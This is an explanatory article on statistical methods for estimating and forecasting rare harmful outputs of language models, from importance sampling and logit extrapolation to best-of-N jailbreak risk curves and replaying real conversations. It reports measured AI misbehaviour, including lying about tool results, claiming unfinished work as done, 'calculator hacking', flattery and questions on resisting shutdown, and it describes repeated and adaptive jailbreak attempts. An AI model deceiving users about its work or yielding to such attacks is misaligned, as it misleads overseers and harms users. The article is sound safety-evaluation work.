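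Angell and colleagues tested five small open models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4. For most requests, 1,000 outputs from the less safe version gave about the same estimate of the original's harm rate as 10,000 outputs from the original. Overall, they report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. They could estimate rates around one in 10,000 from 500 outputs of the less safe version, whereas 500 outputs from the original would have a 95% chance of showing no harm. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in reply to harmless but leading questions, and it helped most where the misbehaviour was rarest.

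The comparison can check only harm rates high enough to show up in 10,000 outputs. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the original model had produced nothing harmful in 10,000 tries, though a tester would most want estimates for these. Some of their estimates are far lower than the rates they could check. For one question about making a person feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated Phi-4's harm rate at five in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by sampling.

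They checked some of the high estimates. For each of 100 requests, they took the rewording with the highest estimated harm rate and sampled the original model 100 times. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of these rewordings, compared with 11% of the requests as first written. So a high estimate seems to mean that harm is common. But when version B's estimates are wrong, they are typically too low, and this check wouldn't catch that.

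The judge's mistakes also matter more than in an ordinary test. If the original model nearly always refuses and the less safe version refuses half the time, refusals have an average weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 1,000 outputs, the estimate rises by about 2/1,000, or 0.2 percentage points, which is twenty times the true harm rate in the worked example.

Angell and colleagues' method needs some harmful outputs as a starting point, which are hard to get when the behaviour is very rare. Yang and colleagues instead train the model to make the rare event more likely, using a score that is informative even when the event doesn't happen. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, for example, the score could reward any output containing the delete command. A penalty discourages the model from concentrating on a few forms of the event,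 though they acknowledge that the penalty can't recover forms that the score ignores.

They tested this on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with more than 300 events as rare as one in a billion. They used events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as certain tokens appearing, so the results don't measure how well the method works for harmful behaviour. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of the estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, using 128 outputs each. These estimates are rough, but 128 outputs from the original model would almost certainly have included no such event. In the tests that were easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events this rare, even with training included.

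Importance sampling requires the probability of each output under both models, so outsiders usually can't use it on a commercial model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes an alternative that doesn't require a less safe version of the model. It samples only from the original model, but devotes more of its sampling to continuing partial outputs that look likely to lead to the rare event.

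### From tested requests to new ones

A harm rate for one request says little about the next. Angell and colleagues estimated a rate of zero for Qwen2.5-7B on the question about gender, but 14% on one of its rewordings. They therefore asked how bad the worst of n new requests is likely to be. Let F(t) be the share of requests with a harm rate of at most t. If the new requests are independent draws from the same source as the tested ones, the probability that at least one has a rate above t is

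1 − F(t)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of the tested requests have a harm rate above 10%. Then F(10%) is 0.99, and among 100 new requests there is a 63% chance of at least one with a rate above 10%.

To test this, Angell and colleagues used 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, 7,725 in all. They estimated F from a random 30% of them, and the formula's predictions closely matched the other 70%. This was probably an easy test, because a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both parts, so the "new" requests were mostly rewordings of ones already used to estimate F. The formula also never predicts a risk above the highest rate in the test, however many requests arrive, so a forecast for many more requests needs a further assumption about the tail of F.

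### Random inputs and activation extrapolation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a related problem in which only the input is random, because the model always picks its top-scoring next token. They wanted to estimate the probability that a random input makes the model pick one particular token, which stood in for a harmful output. Their models had only one, two or four layers, so they could run about four billion random inputs through each to find the true probabilities. They focused on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

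Their version of importance sampling does not need a less safe model. It searches for inputs on which the target token comes close to being the model's top choice, then reweights them by p(x)/q(x), where x is now the input. The method is useful only if the search finds inputs that actually trigger the target.

Wu and Hilton also tried *activation extrapolation*, which avoids that requirement. It fits a simple distribution to the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. In slides on the same work, Wu and Hilton (2025) describe one way of doing this. They record the model's token scores for random inputs and split each set of scores into a part along one important direction and a remainder. They then combine every first part with every remainder and count how often the target scores highest. With 10,000 inputs, this gives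 100 million combinations, enough to detect probabilities far below one in 10,000. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, so the answer can be wrong if large values of one tend to occur with small values of the other.

Wu and Hilton found importance sampling more accurate, but that result depended partly on how they scored the methods. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester in the field wouldn't know. On the same benchmark without this adjustment, importance sampling often found no inputs that triggered the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero. Recombining the scores tended to give overestimates.

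Parulekar and Liu's own method, which reaches the rare event through a series of less rare steps, was usually closer to the truth than either of the other two. But when they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, recombination scored better than their method. Such a penalty may well be right for a safety test, since estimating zero for a harm that does occur is about the worst mistake a tester can make.

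### Drawing a line to the original model

Another approach measures the harm rate in several mixtures of the two models and extrapolates. Reichherzer and colleagues credit this method, *logit path extrapolation*, to Pernice and Aranguri, who proposed it in May 2026. *Logits* are the scores z from which a language model calculates its token probabilities. For each token, the tester runs both models on the text so far and mixes their logits:

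z = (1 − a) · z(less safe) + a · z(original)

The mixture is the less safe version at a = 0 and the original at a = 1. The tester measures how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at values of a where compliance is common enough to count. The tester then fits a straight line to the logarithm of those rates and extends it to a = 1 to estimate the original's compliance rate.

A line might fit because, when a single token decides whether the model complies or refuses, the difference between the logits for complying and refusing changes linearly with a. At temperature 1, this difference is the log-odds of complying. When compliance is rare, the odds and the rate are nearly equal, so the logarithm of the rate is also close to a straight line. A real output has many tokens, and Reichherzer and colleagues point out that a straight line for each token doesn't guarantee one for the whole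 output. The evidence for the line is that it has fitted measured rates fairly well when they are well below 100%.

Suppose the model complies in 10%, 3% and 0.9% of outputs at a = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Each step of 0.1 multiplies the rate by 0.3. The original is three steps further on, so the estimate is

0.9% × 0.3³ = 0.024%

or about 2.4 in 10,000.

Small errors in the slope have a large effect on the estimate, because the original model is twice as far from the middle measurement as the outer two measurements are from each other. A 20% error in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of about 2.6. If the tester took 1,000 outputs at each mixture, the rate of 0.9% comes from only nine harmful outputs, and there could easily have been six or twelve by chance. Refitting the line with six gives 0.9 in 10,000, and with twelve it gives 4.8 in 10,000, about five times as much. The estimate also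 assumes that the line stays straight up to a = 1. If each of the last three steps halved the rate instead of cutting it to 30% of its previous value, the true rate would be about 11 in 10,000.

The first test used Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a copy with its refusal direction removed. Pernice and Aranguri collected 100,000 outputs from the original model for each of 200 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench. They kept the requests with which the model never complied in 100 outputs, then split these by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. A good method should give higher estimates for the requests with which it did. Logit path extrapolation separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many outputs.

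It also did better than importance sampling, but the comparison was rather unfair. The importance sampling took its samples directly from the copy without the refusal direction and used none of the tuning that Angell and colleagues had found to matter.

The score measured only ranking, as the chance that a random request from the first group got a higher estimate than a random one from the second. If every estimate had been 100 times too low, the score would have been the same. The result can help a tester decide which requests to examine more closely, but it doesn't show that the line gives the right rate for any of them.

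### When the two versions do different kinds of harm

In the discussion that followed, a reader gave an invented example in which the line fails, where the harm is insulting the user. The less safe version often uses the word "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon". In the original's outputs, "numbskull" appears once in a million and "buffoon" once in 100,000. As the tester mixes in more of the less safe version, "numbskull" becomes common and makes up nearly all the insults counted. The line therefore leads to the original's rate for that word alone, one in a million. The original's true rate of insults is 11 in a million, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 11.

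The measured points could lie perfectly on the line even if the true curve bends away from it once the rate falls to around one in 100,000. Seeing the bend would take hundreds of thousands of outputs, and the method was supposed to avoid sampling that many.

Something similar could happen with real requests. Angell and colleagues quote a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B about fake passports, which first warns that making one is illegal and then outlines the steps. A version of the model with its refusal direction removed might leave out the warning and answer in quite different words.

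### How close the estimated rates come

Reichherzer and colleagues tested estimated rates directly on a different kind of failure, insecure code. They trained Qwen3-8B to write more secure code and estimated how often it still failed. In one task, it had to compare two secret tokens without revealing anything through the time the comparison took. To make failures common, they shifted the logits in the direction opposite to the change made by training, going past the untrained model. A line fitted to four such settings gave estimates within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts for both the trained and the untrained model, using 87 times fewer outputs. They say this was partly luck, since the line already failed at two points above the fitted range.

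They then reduced the four mixtures to one. The harm rate at a is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful outputs, so its relative change is the average of their relative changes:

slope of log r(a) = average slope of log pₐ(y) over the harmful outputs y

The average is over harmful outputs sampled from the mixture, and pₐ(y) is the probability that the mixture produces y. The tester can calculate each slope on the right from the two models' token probabilities, which are already computed during sampling. In the secret-token task, one batch of 1,024 outputs with 124 failures gave both the rate and the slope. Reichherzer and colleagues choose the mixture by measuring how far its outputs have moved from the untrained model's, which doesn't require judging the outputs.

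They compared 41 estimates with separate direct counts, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. The estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 cases, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. This is much stronger evidence than a ranking, though the test covered only one small model, short pieces of code and a failure that a program can check.

Importance sampling can use the same batches, so the two methods can be compared on identical data. Both worked well when a failure could take only one form. For longer functions, which can fail in several ways, Reichherzer and colleagues checked how many of the failures in the direct count were programs that the amplified model had also written. The table shows five of the twelve cases, with each estimate divided by the direct count, so a value of 1 means the estimate equals the direct count.

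| Failures also written by the amplified model | Extrapolation | Importance sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

Importance sampling performed as version B would suggest. With no overlap, its estimate was 77 times too low in one case and 11 times too high in another, where a single rare failure accounted for most of the estimate. Extrapolation came much closer in both, perhaps because failures in different programs can still become rarer at a similar rate as *a* changes. In the third case, extrapolation was eight times too low. When the overlap was nearly complete, importance sampling was usually better than extrapolation.

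A tester can't use this overlap to choose between the methods, because measuring it requires the direct count. Reichherzer and colleagues report the extrapolated rate and use importance sampling as a cross-check. A large gap between the two estimates is a good reason to distrust both. Agreement is less informative, because in the insults example, importance sampling would also detect only "numbskull" and put the rate at about one in a million.

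## Can a small test predict the risk over many more queries or attempts?

A company may test a language model on 1,000 queries and then release it to people who send millions. Even if the real queries are the same kind as the test queries, the worst of several million is likely to be worse than the worst of 1,000. The risk also grows when one person sends the same request repeatedly until the model gives a harmful answer.

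Forecasting risk over more queries and forecasting it over more attempts are separate problems, though both start from the *elicitation probability* p, the probability that a given query produces the harmful behaviour in a single sample. The risk from the worst of many queries depends on the few with the highest p, while the success rate of repeated attempts depends on the queries with the lowest p, because those are the ones that still have not produced the behaviour after many attempts.

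### The worst of many queries

The formula that Angell and colleagues used to estimate the risk from the worst of n new requests can't give a value above the highest risk in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict higher risks by assuming that the highest elicitation probabilities keep rising in a regular way as the number of queries grows.

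They first turn each elicitation probability into an *elicitation score*:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. It is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, −2.22 for one in 10,000 and 0.37 for 50%. It has no upper or lower limit, so any forecast of the score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. The assumption is that, for large n, this score lies on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of n:

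Q(n) = c + d · log n

Jones and colleagues estimate c and d from the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 test queries, the highest score represents the one-in-1,000 query and the tenth highest represents the one-in-100 query. They then extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the one-in-1,000 query has one in 10,000. The values of −log p are 13.8 and 9.21, so a tenfold increase in n cuts −log p to two-thirds of its value. If log(−log p) plotted against log n is a straight line, every further tenfold increase in n also cuts −log p to two-thirds.

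| Queries | −log p of the worst query | Probability p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.14 | 0.22% |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.73 | 6.5% |

The double logarithm makes a big difference here. The probability itself rose a hundredfold between the first two rows, and a tester who continued that trend would predict 100% at 100,000 queries and an impossible 10,000% at a million.

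Even at 100,000 queries, the worst query gets a harmful answer less than 2% of the time. But the next-worst queries add to the risk. If the model answers each of the 100,000 queries once, the same line implies a little over a 10% chance that at least one answer is harmful.

The forecast is sensitive to errors in the measured scores. The forecast for 100,000 queries would be 6.1% if the one-in-1,000 query had a probability of 0.03% instead of 0.01%, and 0.27% if it had a probability of 0.003%. Drawing a different set of 1,000 queries could easily change the highest score by that much, because it comes from a single query.

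The case for a straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. The line comes from the *Gumbel* pattern, in which the share of values above a given level falls exponentially as the level rises. The argument for choosing Gumbel over the other two is only an analogy. Searching more queries for the worst one is a bit like training a model for more steps, which is known to reduce its error according to a power law. Jones and colleagues leave testing which pattern fits each set of queries to later work.

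### How the forecasts held up

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological substances. For each substance, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries. They split these into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They then used the small sets to forecast the highest elicitation probability in the large ones. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all of which are now old.

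Measuring real harm on that many queries would have required an enormous number of outputs, so the experiment used stand-ins. The main one was the probability that the model produces one particular sentence containing the dangerous information, which takes only a single pass through the model to calculate. It misses answers that give the same information in different words, so it is lower than the real risk. Another was the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it. This can be higher than the real risk, because it is calculated as if the model had already begun the dangerous sentence. The experiment tests whether the tail of the distribution is predictable.

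For comparison, they fitted a normal curve to *all* the scores in the test set, which means assuming that −log p is log-normally distributed.

| Forecasts of the worst query | Line through the top ten scores | Log-normal curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The line's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. But 72% of them were within a factor of ten of the true value, so the other 28% must have been off by well over a factor of 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in percentage points. A tester who sees only one forecast can't tell which group it belongs to.

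More test queries improved the line's forecasts but hardly improved the log-normal curve's. Anthropic's short summary of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives a success rate of 86% instead of 72%. The 86% covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 and leaves out the smaller test sets, which did worse.

The line's advantage was much larger in forecasting how many queries would have a key-word probability above a threshold, such as 50%, that no query in the test had exceeded. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 6, compared with several thousand for the log-normal curve. Small errors in estimating the far tail cause huge errors in the predicted number of queries beyond a threshold.

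In a smaller experiment closer to real harm, Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of only about 1.5. The forecast was above 50% in three-quarters of the cases where the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set. That fraction doesn't measure how often the method would raise a false alarm.

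They also forecast how 100,000 different system prompts would affect Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to multiple-choice questions about topics such as resisting a shutdown. For single questions, the line's average error was 5 percentage points and the log-normal curve's was 12. For scores that combined ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. The line may therefore have less of an advantage when the quantity being forecast is itself an average.

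The forecasts also helped somewhat in choosing between a cheap and an expensive model for writing test queries. They were right about which model would find the worse query 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. They tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

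In all these tests, the small and large sets came from the same source, so the method forecasts the effect of more queries of the same kind. It does not account for differences between real queries and test queries. The large sets were also at most about 1,000 times the size of the small ones. Extending the line in the worked example to a billion queries gives 45% for the worst query, but nobody has checked a forecast for such a large increase in queries.

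Developers could try to make the tail easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) repeatedly splits an AI agent's training tasks into a small set and a large one, forecasts the worst case in the large set with the method of Jones and colleagues, and trains the agent to make the forecast accurate. One attraction is that the test itself is safer than importance sampling, which deliberately provokes many failures and so can be dangerous when an agent acts in the real world.

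### Repeated attempts at the same request

Suppose a user sends the same harmful request N times, perhaps with small variations. The *success rate at N attempts*, S(N), is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the N attempts gets a harmful answer. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SABER for predicting S(N) from a small number of attempts.

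One approach is to estimate each request's success probability from a small test, then calculate the chance of at least one success in N attempts. If 2 of 100 attempts succeed, the estimate is 2%, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or practically 100%. This method can underestimate the risk for requests that never succeed in the test. A request with a true success probability of 0.1% has a 90% chance of no successes in 100 attempts. Its estimated risk would then be zero for any number of attempts, although its true chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts is 63%.

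SABER instead estimates how the success probability θ varies across *all* requests. For one request, N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Feng and colleagues assume that θ follows a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to

θ^(a−1) · (1 − θ)^(b−1)

Averaging (1 − θ)ᴺ over this distribution gives the share of requests that have resisted every attempt:

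1 − S(N) = Γ(a + b) · Γ(b + N) / (Γ(b) · Γ(a + b + N)) ≈ C · N^(−a)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and C doesn't depend on N. The approximation works because the requests that haven't succeeded after N attempts are mostly those with a success probability below about 1/N. Close to zero, the Beta density is roughly proportional to θ^(a−1), so the share of such requests is roughly proportional to N^(−a).

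The tester fits a and b to the number of successes for each request. Dividing the formula for N attempts by the formula for the n attempts in the test then removes C:

1 − S(N) = (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)^a

Suppose 30% of the requests succeed within 100 attempts and a is 0.4. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the share that still fail by 10^(−0.4), or 0.40. That leaves 0.7 × 0.40 = 28% failing, so the success rate is 72%. If a is 0.2, the success rate is only 56% at 1,000 attempts and doesn't reach 72% until 10,000. The success rate at 100 attempts is 30% in both cases, so the tester has to estimate a from how the successes are spread over the requests.

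A small a means that many requests have success probabilities close to zero, so the success rate climbs slowly with more attempts. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small a makes the risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies the opposite. Rearranging the formula gives the number of attempts needed to reach a target success rate. In the worked example, getting from 30% to 95% takes about 73,000 attempts if a is 0.4 and about 54 million if a is 0.2.

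The researchers tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench, using all 12 combinations of three published jailbreak methods, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini) and two automated judges. They made 10,000 attempts at every request to establish the true success rates, then used a random 100 attempts to predict the rate at 1,000.

The abstract gives SABER's average error as 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious approach. The introduction gives 1.25 for what seems to be the same result, but 1.66 is probably right because it matches the average of the 12 errors in the paper's results table.

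This is impressive, but some of the combinations were easy to predict. In five of the 12, the true rate at 1,000 attempts was above 98%, which leaves little room for a large error. The largest error was 6 points, when SABER predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low and two were too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to predict too low, which is the worse kind of error in a safety test because it understates the risk.

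The Beta distribution is an assumption. It passed their statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, too many requests almost always succeeded or almost never did for the distribution to fit. The number of requests also limits precision, and with only 40 the average error rose to 2.9 points. In simulations with 10,000 attempts in total, estimates of *a* were most precise with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests.

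### Rankings that reverse

A system that looks safer than another at one attempt per request can be less safe at 1,000. Suppose model A always gives a harmful answer to 30% of requests and never to the rest, while model B has an independent 5% chance of giving one on each attempt at any request. After one attempt, B's expected share of requests with a harmful answer is one-sixth of A's. B's share passes A's at the seventh attempt, and by 100 attempts it is above 99%, while A's is still 30%.

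Feng and colleagues found that one jailbreak method was more successful than another against GPT-4.1 mini at a single attempt, but the other had overtaken it by 15 attempts. A company that ranked threats by single attempts would have prepared for the method that was less successful at 15.

The ranking of *models* can reverse too. With one of the jailbreak methods and the HarmBench judge, the fitted distributions imply a success rate at one attempt of about 15% for GPT-4.1 mini and 5% for Llama-3.1-8B. At 1,000 attempts, the measured rates were 92.6% for GPT-4.1 mini and 97.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, so Llama had gone from looking three times safer to being slightly worse. With the other judge, the two models were almost level at 1,000 attempts, at 88.6% and 88.0%.

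### An exponent that keeps rising

SABER assumes that every tenfold increase in attempts cuts the share of requests for which every attempt has failed by the same factor. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that this factor changes, and that when there are many attempts, the risk grows faster than a constant factor predicts.

Biroli borrows a *trap model* from physics, in which particles escape from traps by crossing barriers of random height. Here, a harmful answer is the escape. The probability of one is

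p = e^(−α − η/T)

where T is the temperature. The barrier has a part α that depends only on the request and a part η that also depends on the particular variation of its text. Both vary at random, α according to a normal distribution and η according to an exponential one.

The risk over repeated attempts depends on each request's overall barrier E = −log q, where q is the request's average success probability over all variations. After N attempts, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with E above log N. In Biroli's trap model, E is approximately normal across requests, so its upper tail falls off at an increasing rate as E grows. In SABER's model, the upper tail falls off exponentially, which means at a constant rate. The exponent a therefore rises slowly with N in the trap model but stays fixed in SABER's.

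The measurements support an exponent that rises with the number of attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000 with one judge, and from 0.13 to 0.65 with another, or roughly 0.3 for every tenfold increase in attempts. The table uses the same rate of increase for the worked example.

| Attempts | a fixed at 0.2 | a fixed at 0.4 | a starting at 0.4 and rising |
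| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 72% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 89% | 97% |

A rising exponent could explain why SABER's predictions were mostly too low, though neither work tests this.

For each of 400 AdvBench requests, Biroli generated 100 variations and 300 answers to each variation, then fitted the trap model and the Beta distribution to the results. Biroli checked their predictions against a separate run of 10,000 variations per request, with one answer to each. The trap model's predictions for the share of resisting requests were off by a factor of 1.04 to 1.23 on average, depending on the language model and the judge. The Beta distribution's predictions were off by a factor of 1.25 to 1.94. The trap model also did better on requests left out of the fit.

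These comparisons used only two small Qwen models, and most of the experiments varied the requests in a way that requires access to the model's weights. In a single check with variations of ordinary text, the trap model fitted just as well but with different parameter values, so changing the kind of variation means fitting the trap model again.

Biroli also explains a sudden speed-up that other researchers had reported at large N. In a benchmark with a limited number of requests, eventually only the hardest one still resists. From then on, the curve describes that one request and the share that resist falls exponentially, so a tester who extends the curve from beyond that point is forecasting from one request. With more requests, this point comes later.

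### A rule for temperature

The trap model can also predict the success probability at an untested temperature, because only η is divided by T. Suppose a variation of a request has a success probability of 1% at temperature 1, and α is 1.8. The total barrier, α + η/T, is −log 0.01 = 4.6, so η is 2.8. At temperature 0.5, η/T doubles to 5.6 and the success probability falls to e^(−7.4), or 0.06%. At temperature 1.5, η/T is 1.87 and the probability rises to 2.5%.

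Biroli tested this rule on Qwen2.5-3B at temperatures of 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5, using a fit from temperature 1 alone. The rule's errors were one-eighth to one-quarter as large as those of a simpler rule that divides the whole barrier by T.

The rule can only predict more harm at higher temperatures, which is wrong for some models. Libert and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.1's harm rate peaked at a temperature of 0.6 and then fell. An estimate based on a single temperature can't reveal such a peak, so the tester needs at least one measurement at another temperature to check the estimate.

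### Requests that never succeed

Under a Beta distribution, every request has some chance of success, however small, so the predicted success rate approaches 100% as N grows. The same is true of the trap model. If the tested model or an outside filter blocks some requests every time, both methods will overestimate the risk at large N.

Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share π of requests that can never succeed:

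S(N) = (1 − π) · (1 − C · N^(−a))

Suppose 40% of requests are unbreakable (π = 40%) and the other 60% follow a curve with a = 0.4. If 30% of all requests succeed within 100 attempts, 48% succeed within 1,000, compared with 72% in the version without unbreakable requests. The rate never passes 60%, however many attempts a user makes.

The hard part is estimating π. After 100 failures in a row, the success probability could be zero or anything up to 3%. In Biroli's experiments, about 40 of the 400 requests never got an answer that both judges called harmful, even after 10,000 attempts. Biroli kept these requests in the fit and treated them as having a high barrier of unknown height. Leaving out the hardest requests makes a model look less safe than it is. For Llama-3.1-8B, leaving them out roughly doubled the typical success probability.

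### Mistakes by the judge

More attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, a request that never gets a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of counting as a success after 1,000 attempts.

Biroli checked 500 of Qwen2.5-3B's answers by hand. The main judge was a small model called Granite Guardian, and an estimated 14% of the answers it had labelled harmful were actually harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench judge. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 checked answers that Granite Guardian alone had flagged were harmful.

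False alarms made up about 1.4% of all answers to those 20 requests. At that rate, a request that the model always handles safely has a 76% chance of being counted as a success after 100 attempts. The hardest requests determine the curve at large N, so that part of the curve mostly reflected the judge's false alarms.

Judges also miss harmful answers. Of 96 answers that both judges had passed, Biroli found 3 harmful. Both judges passed more than 95% of all answers, so if that rate held, together they missed about four in five of the harmful ones, though three cases are weak evidence for that estimate. The trap model predicted the curve well under both judges' labels, so a good fit doesn't show that the labels are right.

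### Attempts that aren't independent

SABER and the trap model both treat attempts as independent draws from one fixed process, so their predictions depend on what counts as an attempt. Suppose half of all wordings of a request succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do. Ten attempts with ten different wordings have a 65% chance of at least one success. Ten attempts with one randomly chosen wording have a 45% chance, because half the time that wording never succeeds. A tester who repeats a single wording will underestimate the risk from users who vary theirs.

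Attackers who learn from each refusal violate the assumption more seriously. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt and learns enough to double it after every 100 failures. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 96%, compared with 39% for an attacker who learns nothing. A test that stopped at 100 attempts would give the same result for both, about 10%.

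Jones and colleagues likewise tested only attackers who don't adapt, and Biroli says the trap model doesn't describe methods that improve step by step. For an adaptive attacker, testers would have to measure how quickly the success probability rises from one attempt to the next. Neither the fitted line nor the two models of repeated attempts includes that quantity.

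## When do estimates from tests give the wrong answer about real use?

The methods so far estimate the harm rate at particular settings, or for more queries and attempts of the kind already tested. The total harm after a release also depends on how often people use each setting. An estimate can be accurate at every tested setting and still be far too low overall if some real use happens at an untested setting.

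### Weighting each setting by its use

The overall harm rate R is the average of the harm rate r(x) over the usage distribution. If w(x) is the share of real use that takes place at setting x, then

R = Σ w(x) · r(x)

where the sum runs over all settings and the shares add up to 1.

Suppose 99% of use consists of short conversations, and tests have put their harm rate at one in 10,000. The other 1% consists of long conversations. Nobody has tested these, and the tester assumes that they have the same rate, so the estimate of R is 0.01%. If the harm rate in long conversations is really 5%, the true figure is

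0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.06%

which is about six times the estimate. Long conversations make up 1% of use but cause more than four-fifths of the harm.

More tests of short conversations wouldn't help, because they don't measure the harm rate in long ones. That rate could be anything up to 100%, so without an assumption about it, R could be between 0.0099% and just over 1%. Testing a random sample of real use would eventually reveal the problem, but slowly, because only about ten of every 1,000 sampled conversations would be long. There is a 55% chance that none of the 1,000 would be harmful.

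The shares also depend on what the tester counts. If 1% of conversations contain 100 replies each and the rest contain four each, the long conversations account for about 20% of all replies. An estimate of the harm rate per reply should therefore use shares of replies as its weights.

The example isn't far-fetched. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

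### Replaying real conversations

A developer can get the weights roughly right without writing them down by taking its test settings from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations people had with an existing ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model wrote the next reply, and a separate model judged it. The share of replies showing a given misbehaviour is the forecast for the new model. Each kind of conversation appears about as often in the sample as in real use, so the plain average over the sample estimates R directly.

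They forecast 20 behaviours in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Eleven concern the content of the reply, such as hate speech, sexual content or help with violent crime. The other nine are forms of misaligned conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned or claiming to have finished work the model hadn't done. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers improved the method after the model's release and replaced their original forecasts, but they fixed the new ones before they looked at the real rates. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

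### How the forecasts compared with real use

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues compared the method with Challenging Prompts, an ordinary OpenAI evaluation consisting of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at the 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

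Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. The evaluation gave a rate of 0.0% for all four models, so it predicted no change, but the rate in real use went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies for the first model to 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 for the next three.

The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4. All rates are per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.

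| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

On average, replaying conversations scored no better than a much simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one did. Replaying was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, including 8 of the 11 whose rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5 but only 3 of the other 9. Replaying is still useful because a developer mostly wants warning of changes.

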